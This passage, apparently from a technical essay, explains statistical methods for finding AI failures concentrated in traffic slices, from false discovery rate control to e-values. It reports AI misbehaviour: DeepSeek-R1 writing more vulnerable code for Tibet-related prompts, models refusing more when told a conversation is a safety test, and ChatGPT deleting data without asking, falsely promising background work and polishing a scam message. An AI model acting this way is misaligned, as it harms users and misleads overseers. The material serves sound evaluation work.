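Even the prostate study missed most of the genes that differed between the groups. Efron estimates that about 7% of the genes, more than 400, differed, but only 51 had a local false discovery rate of 20% or less. A repeat of the study would probably list about 50 genes again, but hardly any of the same ones. A short list of bad slices may likewise be mostly correct and still leave out most of the bad slices.

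Prior knowledge about a slice can change its local rate considerably. If the company thinks a particular language has a one in 50 chance of being bad, instead of one in 1,000, five failures there imply a 55% chance that it is bad. The company should assign these probabilities before it looks at the failures.

All these calculations assume that every ordinary slice fails at the same rate. Efron shows that the equivalent assumption clearly fails in a comparison of mathematics results for advantaged and disadvantaged students in 3,748 California high schools. In such cases, Efron estimates the behavior of ordinary cases from the data instead of taking it from theory. For AI traffic, suppose ordinary slices have failure rates that average 0.5% but typically differ from that by 0.25 percentage points. An average of about 0.8 ordinary slices would then reach seven failures each week, ten times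 as many as when the rates are identical. Some of those slices do fail slightly more often than average, so flagging them isn't exactly a mistake, but they aren't the kind of slice the company is looking for.

### Overlapping slices

A failure on a Tagalog question about medicine counts in both the Tagalog slice and the medical slice, so their p-values aren't independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, prove that the original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the FDR under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high result in one ordinary slice must never make high results elsewhere less likely. Overlapping slices meet this condition if the company tests only for too many failures and the responses are independent. The proof also covers whole-number results, such as failure counts.

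Clinical trials often have overlapping results too. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a trial of the drug clodronate in patients whose breast cancer had spread to the bones. The trial measured 18 outcomes, several of them closely related, and reported six as significant without correcting for multiple comparisons. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would have kept four and Bonferroni two.

For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli show that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m is enough. With 1,000 slices this sum is about 7.5, so a q of 10% becomes 1.3%, and a lone bad slice needs eight failures to be flagged instead of seven. Bonferroni at 10% also limits the FDR to 10% under any dependence and needs only seven. The modified procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni only when it flags at least eight slices.

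Dependence also makes false alarms come in groups. If a few responses fail by bad luck and each belongs to ten slices, the company may get ten false alarms in one week and then none for months. The FDR is an average, so it doesn't reveal this. Before treating ten alarms as ten problems, the company should check how many responses they share.

### Nested slices

Some slices contain others, as when each of 20 languages contains 50 topics. A company may want to know both which languages are bad and which topics within them. If it tests only the 1,000 language-topic pairs and then groups the alarms by language, the share of false alarms can be much higher among languages than among pairs. Suppose it correctly flags 18 topics in Tagalog and mistakenly flags one in French and one in Hindi. Only 10% of the flagged pairs are false alarms, but two of the three flagged languages are.

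In 2008, Yekutieli published what *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) describes as the only general method up to then for limiting the FDR in such hierarchies. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, propose a procedure called TreeBH that limits false alarms at every level. With languages and topics, it works as follows:

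1. Compute a p-value for each language. One way is Simes' method: sort the p-values of its 50 topics, multiply each by 50 and divide by its rank, and take the smallest result.
2. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the 20 languages at 10%.
3. In each flagged language, apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the 50 topics, with q equal to 10% times the share of languages flagged. If the company has flagged one language in 20, q is 0.5%.

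The stricter q in the third step compensates for choosing the language because its results looked bad. At the topic level, TreeBH limits a weighted average of the false-alarm shares within the flagged languages. Bogomolov and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions about dependence between the tests, and give a modified version that works under any dependence. One of their applications tests for links between gut bacteria and colorectal cancer, using the levels of biological classification.

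When only one slice is bad, TreeBH with Simes' method makes little difference. Seven failures in one Tagalog topic have a p-value of 0.0077%, so the p-value for Tagalog is at most 50 times that, or 0.385%. This is below the limit of 10%/20, or 0.5%, so the company flags Tagalog. The limit for a single topic is then 0.5%/50, or 0.01%, and 0.0077% is below that too, so the company also flags the topic. Six failures would usually be too few to flag either the language or the topic.

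The company could instead calculate the p-value for a language from its total number of failures. This works better if the problem affects the whole language. Suppose every Tagalog topic has a failure rate of 1%, double the usual rate. The 10,000 Tagalog responses then contain about 100 failures instead of 50, and the company detects the problem practically every week. If it tested the topics separately, at least one of the 50 would reach seven failures in only 19% of weeks.

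The total is a poor test for a single bad topic, which adds four failures to the usual 50. The company would then flag Tagalog in about 2% of weeks using the total, compared with 24% using Simes' method. It doesn't know which kind of failure to expect, so it makes sense to run both tests and split the allowed error equally between them.

### Slices too small to reach significance

Every additional test makes the Bonferroni cutoff stricter, but some tests have too little data to reach significance, so they can't produce a false alarm. Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues (2014), in *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, explain Tarone's improvement, which leaves such tests out of the count. They apply it to searches for patterns in graphs, such as substructures that are more common in molecules with a certain activity. These searches can involve billions of candidates.

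Suppose the company compares a new version of its model with the old one by grading 200 responses from each in every slice. If a slice has the same failure rate under both versions, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. The most extreme result is that all the failures come from the new version. With four failures in total, the probability of this is 1/2⁴, or 6.25%, which doesn't meet even the uncorrected 5% level. To reach the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005%, a slice needs at least 15 failures in total, but an ordinary slice averages two.

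Under Tarone's rule, as stated in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2018), the cutoff for every slice is 5%/k, where k is the smallest number for which at most k slices could reach a p-value of 5%/k. In a typical week, about five of the 1,000 slices have seven or more failures in total. With k = 5, the cutoff is 1%, and only those five slices could reach it, because a slice needs at least seven failures to get a p-value that low (1/2⁷ is 0.78%). With k = 4, the cutoff would be 1.25%. The same five slices could reach it, which is more than four, so k is 5.

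The resulting cutoff is 200 times as lenient as Bonferroni's, and the chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%. The company may look at the totals beforehand because they don't reveal which version caused the failures. If the new version fails 2.5% of the time in one slice, Tarone's rule detects this in about 10% of weeks, compared with less than 0.01% for Bonferroni. That is still low power, but the improvement requires no extra grading.

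Zhu and Guo point out that Tarone's rule can flag a result at a strict level but not at a more lenient one. They propose choosing the cutoff by adding up each test's actual chance of reaching it, which avoids this problem and still flags everything that Tarone's rule flags. Statisticians have developed similar adjustments for the FDR.

These methods help much less when the company tests each slice against a known, low failure rate. If that rate is 0.5%, two failures in two responses have a p-value of 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, so even a slice with two responses could in theory pass the Bonferroni cutoff. The company can still skip very small slices, as long as it chooses them by size and not by their failures. It should list the skipped slices as untested, because they haven't been shown to be safe.

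### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek

In CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, the rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% at baseline to 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet, one of 121 settings with 250 responses each. CrowdStrike calls several of its differences statistically significant, but its post doesn't name the test or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. The result for Tibet depends heavily on the choice of baseline:

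| Baseline | p-value | Multiplied by 121 |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, treated as exactly known | 0.1% | 12% |
| 19%, estimated from 250 responses | about 2% | more than 100% |
| 23%, treated as exactly known | 7% | more than 100% |

The result fails a Bonferroni test at 5% even in the first row, which is the most favorable to CrowdStrike. If all the variations were harmless, with a true rate of 19%, the highest of the 120 rates would average about 25.6%, not far below 27.2%.

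The second row is more realistic because the baseline appears to be one of the 121 settings, so it would also have 250 responses. We would then expect about two differences this large among the 121 settings by chance. Sharing one baseline also makes the comparisons dependent, since an unusually low baseline would make every other setting look worse. Benjamini and Yekutieli include comparisons with a single control among the cases where the original procedure can still work.

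The third row concerns the choice of baseline. CrowdStrike reasons that an unbiased model should do equally well in every setting because the added phrases are irrelevant to the coding tasks, but code for an industrial control system might differ for reasons unrelated to politics. The Decoder's early press report on the tests gives a rate of about 23% for standard requests, apparently ones for industrial control systems. Against that baseline, adding Tibet has no significant effect, even before any correction.

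Another problem is that the responses are clustered, with five for each of 50 tasks. If responses to the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 250 responses would contain about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the p-value in the first row would rise from 0.1% to about 3%. But CrowdStrike used the same tasks in every setting. A paired analysis, which compares each task's results between settings, would remove differences in task difficulty and might give stronger evidence.

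Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested how four models responded to harmful requests in six languages, with and without a note saying that the conversation was a safety test. The note increased refusals in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 percentage points on average. For each combination, they considered only the requests whose outcome changed and tested whether the changes went mostly in one direction. After Holm's correction for the 24 tests, 23 of the increases were significant.

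The evidence for other settings in CrowdStrike's study may be stronger. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the early results showed flaws in 42.1% of the code for Islamic State projects, and the model refused 61% of such requests. If CrowdStrike sent 250 requests and received about 98 answers with code, comparing the flaw rate with the 23% rate would give a p-value of roughly 0.02%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 121, giving about 2%, which is below the 5% threshold. However, a model might respond differently to a terrorist group for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics.

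A second strong result would also help the Tibet finding under Benjamini–Hochberg. With 121 tests and a q of 10%, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.083%, just below the Tibet result's 0.1% in the first row. The limit for the second smallest is 0.165%, so the Tibet result would pass if one other setting had a p-value of 0.165% or less. This makes Uren's complaint about selective reporting more important, because nobody can apply the procedure without the other p-values. Uren assumes that the unreported rates, including those for Tibet in other contexts, were less bad.

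CrowdStrike's grader also makes mistakes. Checked against one person's scores for 85 randomly chosen responses, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, so it was wrong on about eight. If such mistakes are equally common in every setting, they would tend to make real differences look smaller. But 85 responses are fewer than one per setting, which is too few to tell whether the grader is stricter when a prompt mentions Tibet.

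CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know why the code got worse, but its tentative explanation is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of behavior has harmful effects elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs". CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups.

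*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) provides separate evidence that DeepSeek's behavior depends on the topic. It compared eight AI systems on 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. R1's answers on DeepSeek's own website differed significantly from those of the other systems, but its answers on Amazon's servers did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics. This suggests that some of the behavior comes from the way DeepSeek runs the model on its website. That can't explain CrowdStrike's results, because CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model directly. The audit also didn't examine code.

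A pooled test of all the Tibet settings would be more informative than the single result. The published list of phrases fits a design of 121 settings, made up of 12 contexts combined with nine options for place or group (counting "none" as an option in both), plus 13 named organizations. If that is the design, 12 settings mention Tibet, with 3,000 responses in total, and another 12 have the same contexts but no place or group. Comparing these two sets would cancel out any effect of the contexts, such as industrial control systems. Making one such comparison for each place or group would also reduce the number of comparisons from 121 to eight.

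If the responses were independent and the rates were around 20%, a difference of 3 percentage points would then have a p-value of about 0.2%, or 1.5% after multiplying by eight. The responses would still come from 50 tasks, so the analysis should again pair them by task. Pooling would also weaken the evidence if the problem occurred only with industrial control systems in Tibet, because an 8-point increase in one of the 12 settings would raise the average by 0.7 points.

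## Searching for unknown slices and confirming them

Every test so far has started from a list of slices written in advance, such as 20 languages with 50 topics each. But the failure may be in a slice that nobody listed. Suppose the company records ten properties of each response, such as language, topic, tool and customer type, and each property has ten equally common values. Then 100 slices are defined by one property, 4,500 by two and 120,000 by three. A three-property slice has 200 graded responses a week, the same as a slice in the running example, but there are 120 times as many slices to check.

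### Searching combinations of properties

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, a tool that looks for combinations of properties on which a model does worse than on the rest of the data. The user chooses how many slices to find and a minimum *effect size*, which is the difference in average error between the slice and the rest, divided by the typical spread of individual errors. The main algorithm has five steps:

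1. List every slice defined by a single property.
2. Calculate each slice's effect size, and set aside the slices below the minimum.
3. Sort the remaining slices from largest to smallest, and use a t-test to check whether each one has significantly more error than the rest of the data.
4. Report the slices that pass, and stop once there are enough.
5. Add one more property to every slice not yet reported, skip any combination that lies inside a reported slice, and return to step 2.

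Suppose the first round reports Tagalog. The second round then tries French medical questions but skips Tagalog medical questions, because those lie inside a slice already on the list. This rule keeps the list short and easy to read, but if the model fails only on Tagalog medical questions, the user learns only that something is wrong with Tagalog. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that the rule can hide the slices with the largest errors.

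Slice Finder would also have trouble detecting rare failures. The bad slice in the running example fails 2.5% of the time instead of 0.5%, which is an effect size of only 0.17. By convention, even 0.2 is small. Several of Chung and colleagues' experiments used a minimum of 0.4, which would require a failure rate of about 9%. At that minimum, Step 2 would set the bad slice aside without testing it.

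Sagadeeva and Boehm's own tool, SliceLine, gives every slice a score:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all responses / slice responses − 1)

The first part raises the score of slices with high error rates, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets the balance between them. The search is exact, so it always finds the slices with the highest scores. It is also fast, because adding a property to a slice can never add responses or errors. Once a slice is too small or has too few errors to score among the highest, SliceLine can skip every narrower slice within it.

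By default, SliceLine ignores slices with less than 1% of the data, and the bad slice has 0.1%. Even without that limit, the bad slice would have a positive score only if α were above 99.6%. Both tools look for large slices that noticeably affect overall accuracy. A company looking for rare misbehavior would have to relax the tools' settings, which would produce many more chance findings.

### Why a search makes p-values invalid

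A p-value is valid only for a slice that someone chose before seeing the data, whereas a search chooses slices because they did badly.

Even if all 120,000 three-property slices are ordinary, about 420 have five or more failures in an average week, and about one has eight or more. A list of the ten worst would therefore be full of tiny p-values. Multiplying those p-values by ten wouldn't correct them, because any of the 124,600 slices searched could have made the list. With a Bonferroni correction for all of them, a slice needs ten failures to be flagged. The test then detects the bad slice in only 3% of weeks, compared with 13% when the company tests 1,000 slices.

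Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, a method that allocates an allowance for false positives across a sequence of tests. But it tests only slices that have already passed the effect-size minimum on the same data, which favors slices that performed badly by chance. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely with SliceLine because the slices are usually large, the list is short and people inspect it. This argument gets weaker as the minimum slice size falls.

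### Clustering similar inputs

Slice Finder and SliceLine need a table of recorded properties, which images and free text don't come with. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, propose a method that works without one:

1. Convert each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar meaning. Domino uses embeddings that also work for text, so a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar numbers.
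2. Group inputs that have similar embeddings, the same correct answer and the same prediction from the model. This favors groups in which the model makes one kind of mistake.
3. Average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average for its class, and find the closest match among thousands of candidate phrases. That phrase becomes the group's description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in which a model did worse on a known slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. The rare slices made up between 1% and 10% of their class, far more than a slice with a thousandth of the traffic. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security about slices the tools miss.

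A cluster on which the model does badly can also be misleading. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out that the model often does no worse on the complete concept the cluster seems to represent. For example, a cluster described as "Tagalog questions about doses" might contain mostly failures and leave out hundreds of similar questions that the model answered well. The company should turn the description into a rule, apply it to all the traffic and count the failures again. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) involves people earlier, asking them whether selected examples belong to a suspected pattern and using their answers to refine it.

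### Asking language models for explanations

A language model can read examples of failures and suggest what they have in common. *LADDER* (2024) does this for image classifiers, using a language model to read sentences associated with the errors and propose attributes that the classifier may rely on too much. It then checks whether the classifier does worse on images without each attribute. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention a real case of such reliance, where models learned to detect collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them, and so often made mistakes on patients without drains. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a statistical test of whether errors become more likely as the proposed feature gets stronger.

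*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model before and after a change. The researchers group prompts by topic and collect responses from both versions. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes a difference between the versions. A second language model is given the description and single responses to prompts that were not used to write it, without labels showing which version wrote each one, and scores how well each response fits the description. A description passes if the scores separate the two versions after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% across all the descriptions.

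In one test, the researchers examined a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values passed. About 10 of the 50 based on text-completion prompts did, and they showed that the changed model more often left sentences incomplete or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, as the second language model would tell the two versions apart about 59% of the time when given one response from each, compared with 50% by guessing.

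Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it relies on typical responses. If the bad slice in the running example were one of their groups, 20 responses from it would contain no failures 60% of the time, and the language model would then have no failures to describe.

### Starting from the user's reaction

OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The judges then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and AI models group the diagnosed problems by theme.

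Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or making a backup. In another, it repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. The method also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being given a list of failures to look for.

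A doubled rate helps investigators decide where to look first, but most violations may be elsewhere. Sheahan doesn't report how often users' moods worsen. If moods worsened in 10% of conversations, and those conversations were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would account for only 18% of conversations with violations.

The method also can't find failures that users don't notice or mind. A programmer who receives working code with a security flaw, as in CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek, has no reason to be upset. Some users even like harmful responses. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort people's beliefs or take over their personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this were rated positively more often than average.

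Harm to other people may not show in the user's mood either. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges found it only because they mistook the distress described in the message for the user's own, and Sheahan calls the detection fortunate. When an AI agent works without supervision, there may be no user reaction at all.

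AI judges can also miss problems that are visible in the conversation. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that people who read a batch of conversations with an AI agent for transactions found nine systematic problems. The automated pipeline had caught two of them. Because there were only nine problems, the 95% interval for the share caught is wide, from 6% to 55%.

### Decoys and a holdout check

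All these methods produce suspicions that the company still has to confirm. JANUS, the procedure proposed in *Measurement Under Selection*, does this in two stages. It starts from a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and randomly divides the data into a discovery set and a holdout. The steps are:

1. In the discovery set, calculate each property's *lift*, which is the error rate with the property minus the error rate without it.
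2. Create *decoys* by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes and no labels among the examples. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original, but any link to the errors is due to chance.
3. For each possible cutoff, count the real properties and the decoys whose lift is at least that large in either direction. The estimated false discovery proportion is (number of properties / number of decoys) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass.
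4. Use the lowest cutoff at which this estimate is at most 10%.
5. In the holdout, confirm a property only if its lift has the same sign as before and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough examples on both sides.

If five of 41 properties and one of 100 decoys pass a cutoff, the estimated proportion of false positives among those five properties is 41/100 × 1/5, or 8.2%, which is acceptable. If two decoys pass, the estimate is 16.4%, and the cutoff has to rise.

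The researchers first tested JANUS on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of tables. They made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. Claude got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved the longer chain of lookups, so they reflect one problem. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came near the ends of the tables.

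JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine found groups of LongBench v2 questions with error rates of 85–93%, compared with 51% overall. JANUS didn't test those groups because SliceLine searched a different set of combinations, so it is unknown whether they reflect real weaknesses. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, gave the same results as JANUS on all three datasets.

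To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. In separate simulations, they gave one property a real effect and measured how large that effect had to be for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

| | Controlled test | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Properties / decoys | 10 / 200 | 7 / 100 | 41 / 100 |
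| JANUS selects something by chance | 11.0% | 9.9% | 23.0% |
| JANUS confirms something by chance | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg selects something by chance | 5.4% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg confirms something by chance | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Difference that JANUS confirms 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

The 23% comes largely from having too few decoys. When there are no real patterns, properties and decoys are interchangeable, so the largest of the 141 lifts belongs to a real property about 41 times in 141, or 29%. When it does, no decoy passes a cutoff set at that lift, and JANUS estimates a false discovery proportion of zero. The measured rate is somewhat lower than 29%, probably because the properties overlap and some lifts are tied. With 1,000 decoys, the measured rate fell to 9.8%. JANUS has no formal guarantee for the false discovery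 rate, so Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice whenever valid p-values are available.

JANUS could have missed substantial patterns in the public benchmarks. According to the power results, if a property raised the error rate by 15 points, JANUS would confirm it less than 10% of the time. The 10-point minimum in step 5 would also rule out the bad slice in the running example, which is only 2 points worse than the others, so a company looking for rare failures would need a much lower minimum.

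An earlier analysis of LongBench v2, which used a different split, shows why the holdout matters. In the discovery set, Claude's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on questions with a high density of names than on other questions (p = 0.008). In the holdout, the difference was only 5 points. The researchers had examined 34 properties, so luck probably exaggerated the first result, although a smaller effect could still be real.

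The holdout works only if nothing in it has influenced the search. If a language model proposes properties after reading some of the errors, JANUS requires those errors to come from a third set of examples, separate from the discovery and holdout sets. A company also can't use the same holdout to adjust its cutoffs and to confirm its findings.

### One guarantee for every subgroup

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, avoid a holdout by calculating bounds for all subgroups that hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The company can then search the same data as much as it likes, because the guarantee already covers whichever subgroup it picks.

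Their method uses the *bootstrap*, which estimates the effects of chance by repeatedly resampling the data. To get a lower bound on the error rate of every subgroup, the auditor does the following:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing the same example to appear more than once.
2. For each subgroup, subtract its error rate in the original data from its rate in the new sample, and scale the difference to account for the subgroup's size.
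3. Record the largest scaled difference across all subgroups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of these largest differences don't exceed.
5. Convert that value back into a margin for each subgroup, and subtract the margin from the subgroup's observed error rate.

The margin allows for the largest chance deviation in any subgroup, so it also covers the subgroup that looks worst. Overlapping subgroups tend to deviate together in the resamples. The method accounts for this, so it can be less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

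The guarantee holds only if the examples are independent draws from the same population, which repeated requests from one user would violate. The auditor must also fix the collection of possible subgroups in advance, but can choose later which ones to examine. The collection can be infinite, but it can't be flexible enough to pick out any arbitrary set of examples. Ranges of age or income qualify, and so does any finite list. Explanations that a language model generates after reading the errors don't qualify unless the auditor can specify in advance every explanation it might generate.

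The guarantee is also exact only for very large samples. In Cherian and Candès's simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81–87% of the time with 100 to 400 examples and 88–91% of the time with 1,600.

When the goal is to find bad subgroups rather than certify good ones, Cherian and Candès consider a false alarm less serious, so they control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. They calculate a bootstrap p-value for each subgroup and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They tested this on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with data on 6,781 people. At an FDR of 10%, the method flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25 as having a false-positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. If the collection of subgroups is infinite, they recommend using half the data to choose a short list of subgroups and the other half to test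 them.

### Small slices

Small slices are difficult for the bootstrap because their error rates vary so much. Cherian and Candès's method therefore widens the margin for any subgroup whose share of the data is below a chosen threshold (1% in their examples). Each slice in the running example has 0.1%. If the company also included whole languages and topics in the collection, the margin for a single slice would be about 50 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 2.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would narrow the margin, but the bootstrap would then rely on slices with about one failure each. A slice with no failures has none in any resample, so its failure rate would appear to have no uncertainty.

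An exact Bonferroni test avoids these problems and limits false alarms across all slices together. The table compares it with two ways of confirming slices on separate data. All three keep the chance of any false alarm in a week at or below 5%, assuming a perfect grader. The percentages are the share of weeks in which the company finds the bad slice.

| Method | 1,000 slices listed in advance | Search of 124,600 slices |
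|---|---|---|
| Test all slices on all the data | 13% | 3% |
| Search half the data, confirm on the other half | 11% | 3% |
| Search all the data, confirm on 1,000 fresh responses per suspicious slice | 74% | 24% |

Splitting the existing data in half gains nothing here. The second test has fewer slices to correct for, but each half has only 100 responses per slice, and the bad slice must stand out in both. Fresh responses work much better because the company grades them only for slices that the search flags. In the first column, it would follow up every slice with at least four failures. That is about 20 slices a week, which adds 20,000 responses to the usual 200,000. In the second, it would follow up every slice with at least seven failures, or about ten slices. A thousand fresh responses per slice are almost always enough to distinguish a failure rate of 2.5% from one of 0.5%, so nearly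 all the remaining misses occur because the search didn't flag the bad slice.

Fresh responses may be scarce or unavailable, as when a slice gets only 200 requests a week or an outside auditor has a fixed set of records. Bounds that hold for all slices at once are then a reasonable choice if the slices are large enough. They also suit a company that wants to show that the model behaves well in every slice, because a holdout check covers only the slices that already looked suspicious.

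## Checking the same slices week after week

The corrections described so far limit false alarms in one week's tests, but a monitoring system repeats those tests every week. A company that tests one ordinary slice every week at an exact 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). In the running example, the uncorrected rule of four failures produces about 19 false alarms a week, or close to 1,000 a year. Even the Bonferroni rule, which requires eight failures, has a 38% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

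The company could apply the Bonferroni correction to all 52,000 tests in the year. A slice would then need ten failures in a single week to raise an alarm. The bad slice has that many in only 3% of weeks, so finding it would take 33 weeks on average. This rule is slow because it uses only one week's data at a time, so a slice with five failures every week for two months would never raise an alarm.

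Recalculating the p-value every week from all the failures since the start brings back the false alarms. An ordinary p-value assumes that the sample size was chosen in advance. Someone who keeps adding data until the p-value falls below 5% will eventually succeed, even in a slice with a normal failure rate.

### Multiplying the evidence

An *e-value* measures the evidence that a slice is not ordinary. It is never negative, and in an ordinary slice it averages at most 1. One example from Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, is the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the data in a bad slice divided by their probability in an ordinary one. A failure is five times as likely in the bad slice (2.5% / 0.5%), and a good response is 0.98 times as likely (97.5% / 99.5%). The e-value for a week with k failures is then

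5^k × (97.5 / 99.5)^(200 − k)

The company starts at 1 and multiplies by each new week's e-value. The table follows two slices through four invented weeks.

| Week | Failures, bad slice | Week's e-value | Running product | Failures, ordinary slice | Week's e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 6 | 304 | 3,550 | 4 | 11.7 | 1.03 |
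| 3 | 2 | 0.45 | 1,590 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 5 | 60 | 95,000 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.0016 |

The company flags the slice once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest chance of a false alarm it will accept. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20, which the bad slice passes in the second week. Ville's inequality guarantees that an ordinary slice has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the company watches it (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025, *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*).

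The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, the average final amount can't exceed $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call a running product of this kind an *e-process*, and they call tests that stay valid no matter how often you check the results *anytime-valid*.

The company has to choose the failure rate it is looking for, and a poor choice makes the test less sensitive. With the formula above, the product tends to shrink in any slice that fails less than about 1.25% of the time, so the company would probably never detect a slice whose failure rate had doubled to 1%. It can avoid this by calculating a product for each of several rates, such as 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and averaging them. The average is still a valid e-process and is always at least a quarter of the largest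 of the four products.

### Combining e-values across slices

Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version, *e-BH*, ranks the m slices from largest e-value to smallest and gives each a limit of m / (q × rank), where q is again the maximum FDR. As before, the company flags every slice down to the last one whose e-value is at least its limit.

With 1,000 slices and a q of 10%, the limits are 10,000, 5,000, 3,333 and so on. A lone bad slice therefore needs a product of 10,000. The bad slice in the table reaches that in week four.

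Unlike the original procedure, e-BH limits the FDR under any kind of dependence between slices. If it flags r slices, each has an e-value of at least m / (q × r). Each false alarm makes up 1/r of the list, and 1/r is at most q/m times that slice's e-value. An ordinary slice's e-value averages at most 1, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when slices overlap, so the average share of false alarms is at most q.

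In the running example, the bad slice's e-value takes about three weeks on average to reach 10,000, and 85% of the time it gets there within four weeks. The chance that even one of the ordinary slices ever reaches 10,000 is at most 10%. Running the original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure afresh each week, with its cutoff of seven failures, would take about four weeks on average to flag the bad slice and would produce four false alarms a year. The e-values do better because they keep the evidence from earlier weeks. In the first week they are less sensitive, since a slice needs nine failures rather than seven to be flagged. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often give more power when their assumptions hold.

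The company may also grade extra responses from slices whose products are rising. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH still limits the FDR even when earlier results determine where the next data come from and when to stop collecting them.

A slice can lose its flag, however. If the bad slice in the table had only one failure in week five, its product would fall to about 8,400, below the limit. The company can safely keep a flag on any slice that has ever reached 10,000, because Ville's inequality and the Bonferroni correction together cover that case. They don't cover flags that relied on the lower limits. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that applying e-BH to each slice's highest value so far can push the FDR above q, by about 8% in their example. They describe formulas that shrink the highest value enough to restore the guarantee, but flagging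 a slice then requires a much higher value. If the company flagged 100 slices, one of these formulas would require a highest value of about 8,100 instead of 100, not much less than the 10,000 that Bonferroni requires.

### Slices that turn bad later

The simple product responds slowly to a change. While the slice is behaving normally, the product typically falls each week to about 9% of its previous value, so after 20 weeks it is around 10⁻²¹. If the slice then turned bad, the product would take about 12 weeks to climb back to 1 and another three to reach 10,000.

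Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, avoid this with *e-detectors*, which keep restarting the count. One version uses the rule

new value = max(old value, 1) × this week's e-value

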